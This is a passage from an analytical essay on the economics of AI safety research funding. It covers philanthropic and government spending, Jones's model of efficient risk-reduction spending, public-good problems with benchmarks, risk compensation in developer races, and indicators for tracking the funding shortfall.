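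Government money should be counted separately, because taxpayers don't choose their contributions. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which companies and foundations also contribute. In the United States, two government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on problems such as interpretability and control. These sums are small compared with the philanthropic total, though they exclude what governments spend on their own institutes.

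Foundation spending more than tripled in a year when research was getting cheaper. If the unit cost fell to 0.51 of its old level and nothing else changed, that would imply a price elasticity of about 2.8. But Coefficient Giving gives other reasons for the increase. Its staff now expect transformative AI sooner, and they want the field to be ready for new donors. They also say that staff time is the main limit on how fast they can grow. A funder in that position won't spend more just because research gets cheaper, although each grant will buy more. Some of the new money also raises the cost of research, because Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to pay higher salaries.

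### How much would be worth spending

The best-known estimate of the efficient level comes from Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

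His model has one representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk. At the optimum, with s for the share of income that goes on reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

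This is close to a Samuelson condition, because the representative person chooses for everybody at once and so considers how everyone's spending benefits the whole group.

The full model lets effectiveness change with spending. In the baseline, the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The baseline also assumes that people place no value on future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

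Changing one assumption at a time puts optimal spending between 5.9 and 29.5 per cent of GDP. The low figure applies if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, and the high figure applies if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then drew 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the draws. It was zero in 33 per cent of the draws, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

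### Why the resulting ratio is so uncertain

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, October 2025) compares Jones's figures with global spending of just over $100 million in 2024. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The post values 1 per cent of US GDP at about $290 billion, so 8.1 per cent would be about $2.3 trillion. The table compares both amounts with three figures for actual spending, the last of which is a generous guess that includes the companies' own work.

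| Actual spending | Share of $290 billion | Share of $2.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion (2024) | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| $1.85 billion (foundations, 2026) | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| $10 billion (with companies, a guess) | 3.4% | 0.4% |

The ratio varies by a factor of about 800 within the table, and in a third of Jones's draws any spending would be too much. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, put actual spending at 0.03 per cent of what Jones said could be justified, which matches the top figure in the table's middle column. But if the $100 million figure was meant to include security and training, it was too low even for 2024, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to safety, security and training.

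A bigger problem is that Jones's optimum covers every way of reducing the risk, not just research. Most of the 4 per cent of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was lost business rather than medical research. The equivalent for AI might be releasing models later or keeping them out of some uses. So research could be adequately funded even if the total effort to reduce the risk were far too low.

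Jones also had no data on how much risk a dollar removes, so he assumed a wide range. His answer depends heavily on that range, and the true value might lie outside it. At hundreds of billions of dollars a year, the field would run out of experienced researchers long before it ran out of money, and each unit of research would cost more. On the other hand, he counts only the benefits to Americans, although people everywhere would share in them.

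One reader of the post objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates them by cost-effectiveness, can save a life for about $5,000. That is about 1/2,000 of the $10 million Jones uses. The objection is serious for a donor who wants to save the most lives, but it is weaker against the efficient level, because the Samuelson condition adds up what the beneficiaries themselves would pay, and Americans pay very large sums to reduce their own risk of death.

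So the ratio is very probably low, unless the risk is tiny or research hardly reduces it. Jones thinks the outcome without government action is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. We can't tell from his estimate whether R is closer to 0.0001 or 0.1.

### What companies gain from paying

A company may pay for safety because accidents drive away customers, bring fines or damage its reputation. Tsoy models one AI provider and the competing firms that build on its language model. In this setup, the firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The provider bears none of that cost directly, but it can charge more for access to a safer model.

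In the model, firms buy safety training data at λ per unit, and accidents fall as they buy more, at a rate that depends on a constant β. As long as the firms do some of the work themselves, the level of safety they choose is proportional to λ^(−1/(1+β)). The price elasticity is therefore 1/(1+β), which is always below 1. If β is 1, halving the cost raises the level of safety by 41 per cent and lowers spending on it by 29 per cent.

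The firms buy more safety than is most profitable for the industry because each is partly trying to take business from the others. The size of this excess depends on the number of firms and how similar their products are, but not on λ. With four firms, moderately similar products and a β of 1, they choose 1.41 times the most profitable level, both before and after a fall in cost.

The provider's underinvestment can be large. If it has half of the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and its data are only moderately useful for the firms' own tasks, it does about a quarter of the safety training that the industry as a whole would choose. This ratio also doesn't depend on cost. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but they can't arrange this because each bargains with it separately.

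Making safety work cheaper for the provider alone may not increase the total amount done. When the provider does more, the firms cut back by the same amount, until the provider's work exceeds what the firms would have wanted anyway. If costs fall by the same proportion for everyone, the firms do more and the total rises.

Since spending on safety falls as safety gets cheaper, companies that think in this way will have more money for other things, including more powerful models. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, and its measure of market welfare ignores harm to consumers from accidents. Cheaper safety gives companies no new reason to consider either.

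Other evidence on companies' motives is thinner. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a hurried but reasonable developer that gives up some usefulness for safety. If extra usefulness matters less to the developer the more it already has, it will be willing to give up more as AI models improve. The post adds that lost usefulness may account for less than half of what determines whether a safety measure is politically feasible, so the tradeoff model is a poor guide in some cases.

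Journalists have found less reason for optimism. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race for dominance may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

### Tests that wear out

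Published tests of AI models are the clearest public good in the field, and their makers have incentives to produce too few. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models a test maker who collects only a fraction of the test's value to society and stops investing when that fraction of the marginal benefit equals the cost. A maker who collects a tenth of the value is in the same position as one of ten identical providers. If demand has a constant elasticity of 1, such a maker supplies a tenth of the efficient amount.

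Tests also lose their value as models improve. A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do, and once they all answer it correctly, it no longer helps distinguish between them. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, lasted about 18 months before models outperformed people on it. Questions that leak into training data lose their value sooner. Replacing outdated questions takes experts who can write problems at the limit of what models can do, and the paper assumes that the cost rises at an increasing rate as the problems get harder.

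The need for harder tests as AI improves can cancel the savings from cheap research agents. If agents halve the cost of a test of given difficulty, but a useful test must be hard enough to cost twice as much, the unit cost of a useful test doesn't change. The paper's cost curve is an assumption, though, and AI systems may become good at writing hard questions themselves.

Publishing test questions creates a further difficulty, because a company can train on them and the test then measures memory. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping a live pool of questions secret, making the procedures public, and having independent management. The public good would then be the trustworthy result.

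### A few problems solved for good, or a growing need

Whether cheaper research narrows the shortfall depends partly on whether the field will ever have enough research. There is a reasonable case that it will, because a method that stops models from deceiving their users has to be invented only once, and everyone can then copy it. Wulfsohn thought that the hardest technical problems might need only one success. In Anthropic's August study, methods that agents found on small models still worked on larger ones. If the number of such problems is limited, voluntary funders will eventually pay for nearly all the useful work, as they do in the satiation examples.

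The opposing case is that each generation of models brings new problems. Tests become less useful over time, and a fix for today's models may fail on later models that behave differently. Coefficient Giving still reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and expects to keep rejecting good proposals, so the field is evidently not close to satiation. More capable models may also raise the risk itself, which would make each unit of research more valuable.

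Jones's model can be used to compare these cases, because each dollar removes more risk when research is cheaper. The table shows the new solutions to his equation after the unit cost falls to 51% of its old level. In the last column, voluntary spending stays the same by assumption, so R changes only because efficient spending does.

| Starting point | Efficient spending before | Efficient spending after | Efficient quantity | Change in R |
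|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 13.4% | × 1.7 | +18% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 15.0% | × 4.1 | −52% |
| Only a tenth of the risk is removable | 0 | 3.2% | from zero | falls |
| Baseline, but the risk doubles as costs fall | 15.8% | 17.8% | × 2.2 | −11% |

In the baseline, society already removes most of the risk that it can, and cheaper research lets it remove more while spending less. If research starts out only weakly effective, a fall in cost makes much more of it worth buying, and voluntary provision falls further short of that amount. Cheaper research can also create a shortfall where none existed, as in the third row.

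The last row shows why a growing need is hard to detect in price data. The efficient level rises because the risk has changed, not because people respond strongly to cost, so someone who estimated the elasticity correctly would still expect R to improve.

Both cases probably apply to different parts of the field. Cheap agents seem able to solve most of the well-defined failures in existing models. The need to test and supervise the next generation seems more likely to keep growing, and that work is also the hardest for agents to take over. If so, voluntary funding will first approach the efficient level in research that was already easiest to automate, and the remaining shortfall will increasingly be in testing and supervision.

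### A worked scenario

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose ten identical funders have the preferences used earlier, with α = 0.5, and labour that agents can do made up half of the unit cost. The unit cost then falls from 1 to 0.51. The formula for R gives the following results, and the last column shows the case in which that labour made up 90 per cent of the cost.

| σ | Voluntary quantity at 0.51 | Efficient quantity at 0.51 | R at a cost of 1 | R at 0.51 | R at 0.12 |
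|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 3.5 | × 2.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 1 | × 2.0 | × 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The proportional shortfall narrows from 90 to 83 per cent if funders switch readily to cheaper research, stays at 82 per cent with a σ of 1, and widens from 62 to 64 per cent with a σ of 0.5. All three groups get substantially more research, but none gets close to the level that is efficient at a cost of 0.51.

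The scenario exaggerates how far R is likely to move, because its funders start by spending 9 per cent of their income on safety research. If they started at 1 per cent, R would rise only from 0.02 to 0.03 with a σ of 2. Foundations can spend a much larger share than 1 per cent. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, more than a third of it to AI safety and related work. But almost everyone would benefit from safer AI, and spending on the research is a tiny share of their combined income. Counting the benefits to people other than the funders would also raise the efficient level well above what ten funders would choose for themselves.

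For an AI company, even the direction is doubtful, because capability research is getting cheaper too.

A roughly constant ratio is therefore a sensible starting assumption for the field as a whole. Someone who expects a large improvement needs to show that useful research is close to running out or that funders will move most of their budgets into safety research. Predicting a large deterioration requires showing that the efficient level is growing much faster than costs are falling, as it would if research were only weakly effective today or the risk rose steeply.

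### When developers spend the extra safety on speed

The analysis so far has assumed that more safety research means more safety, but a developer might use better safety methods to build riskier systems faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is drivers who go faster because they wear seat belts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may be an example in AI, because it makes models more reliable and may have made companies more willing to release powerful ones.

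Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of this problem. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of it. In the model, companies compete to build a powerful technology, and each chooses how much safety to trade for performance. A safety breakthrough lets them have more safety at the same performance, but they can instead accept the old level of risk and build something more capable, which helps them beat their rivals.

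Suppose that each point of performance adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, and that competition drives a company to 20 points, so the risk is 20 per cent. A breakthrough then halves the risk per point. If the company stayed at 20 points, the risk would fall to 10 per cent. If competition drives the company to 30 points, the risk is 15 per cent and half of the benefit is lost. At 40 points the risk is back to 20 per cent, and beyond 40 it is higher than it was before the breakthrough.

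*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post by Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains when total risk can rise in the model. The safety improvement has to work at every level of performance, and the rule that decides who wins the race has to have a particular mathematical form. The group considers both conditions restrictive and thinks an increase in risk is highly unlikely in practice. It is much easier to find cases where part or even all of the safety benefit is lost.

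Performance has limits, which counts against the pessimistic version. If nobody could build anything beyond 25 points in the example, the risk after the breakthrough could not exceed 12.5 per cent. Companies that care little about safety will already be close to such a limit, so a safety improvement always reduces their risk. Fairly careful companies have more room to speed up, so small improvements may do little good until costs fall far enough to bring these companies to the limit too.

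This implies, oddly, that cheaper safety research should help now if Mills's insiders are right that the race leaves little room for safety, because the leading companies would then be near the limit. But the limit is moving outwards quickly. Modeling Cooperation's model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement encourages researchers to push the limit out, although the group expects the offset to be smaller in that case than among careful companies.

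Where the resources for safety come from also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking extra computing power for safety from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time to learn but makes customers wait longer for better services. Taking it from customers doesn't cause this delay. In Gan's baseline, a large early shift from customers to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. These numbers depend on assumed rates of learning, but they suggest that funding safety without slowing capability research could still reduce the risk substantially, as long as the company doesn't respond by speeding up.

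Because of risk compensation, the provision ratio can rise as the number of research results approaches its efficient level, even though the public gets little of the safety it wanted. The efficient level would then also be lower than it looks, because part of each result's benefit goes to developers as extra performance. Rules that cap risk or slow releases would make research more valuable, since developers could no longer trade the extra safety for performance.

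### What to watch

The most direct sign of how companies respond would be the share of their automated research labour that they devote to safety. Anthropic's figures come close to showing this. Besides the 6 per cent for safety, it estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of its research computing in the same week, but it did not say how much of that work was for safety. If the share was also 6 per cent, automated safety research used about 0.7 per cent of the company's research computing. If safety's share of automated research rose as agents got cheaper, that would suggest that the company was moving resources towards safety. However, one week is too short to show a trend, and a single company may not be typical.

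Research that stays inside a company is at best partly a public good, so the share of safety results that companies publish also matters. Outsiders can't calculate that share because they don't know how many results go unpublished. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead measures the share of published research that concerns safety. It used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. By the end of 2025, the safety share had fallen markedly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. The study acknowledges that the fall at Anthropic may only reflect more publishing about its products, and that a blog post is not the same unit of output as a paper.

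Rejected grant applications give some idea of what further research would be worth. In July 2026 a small fund called grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. If the number of good rejected projects shrinks as research gets cheaper, the field may be approaching satiation. A growing number would suggest that the efficient level of research is rising faster than funding, though a shortage of grantmakers could have the same effect.

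It would also help to know how long a new safety test remains useful and how much it costs to replace. If tests began to last longer or became cheaper to replace, that would weaken the case that the need for safety research grows as AI becomes more capable. An observer could detect risk compensation by checking whether companies shorten their testing periods or give models more freedom soon after a safety advance. Records of accidents and near misses would be even better evidence, since they measure safety and not just the effort put into it.
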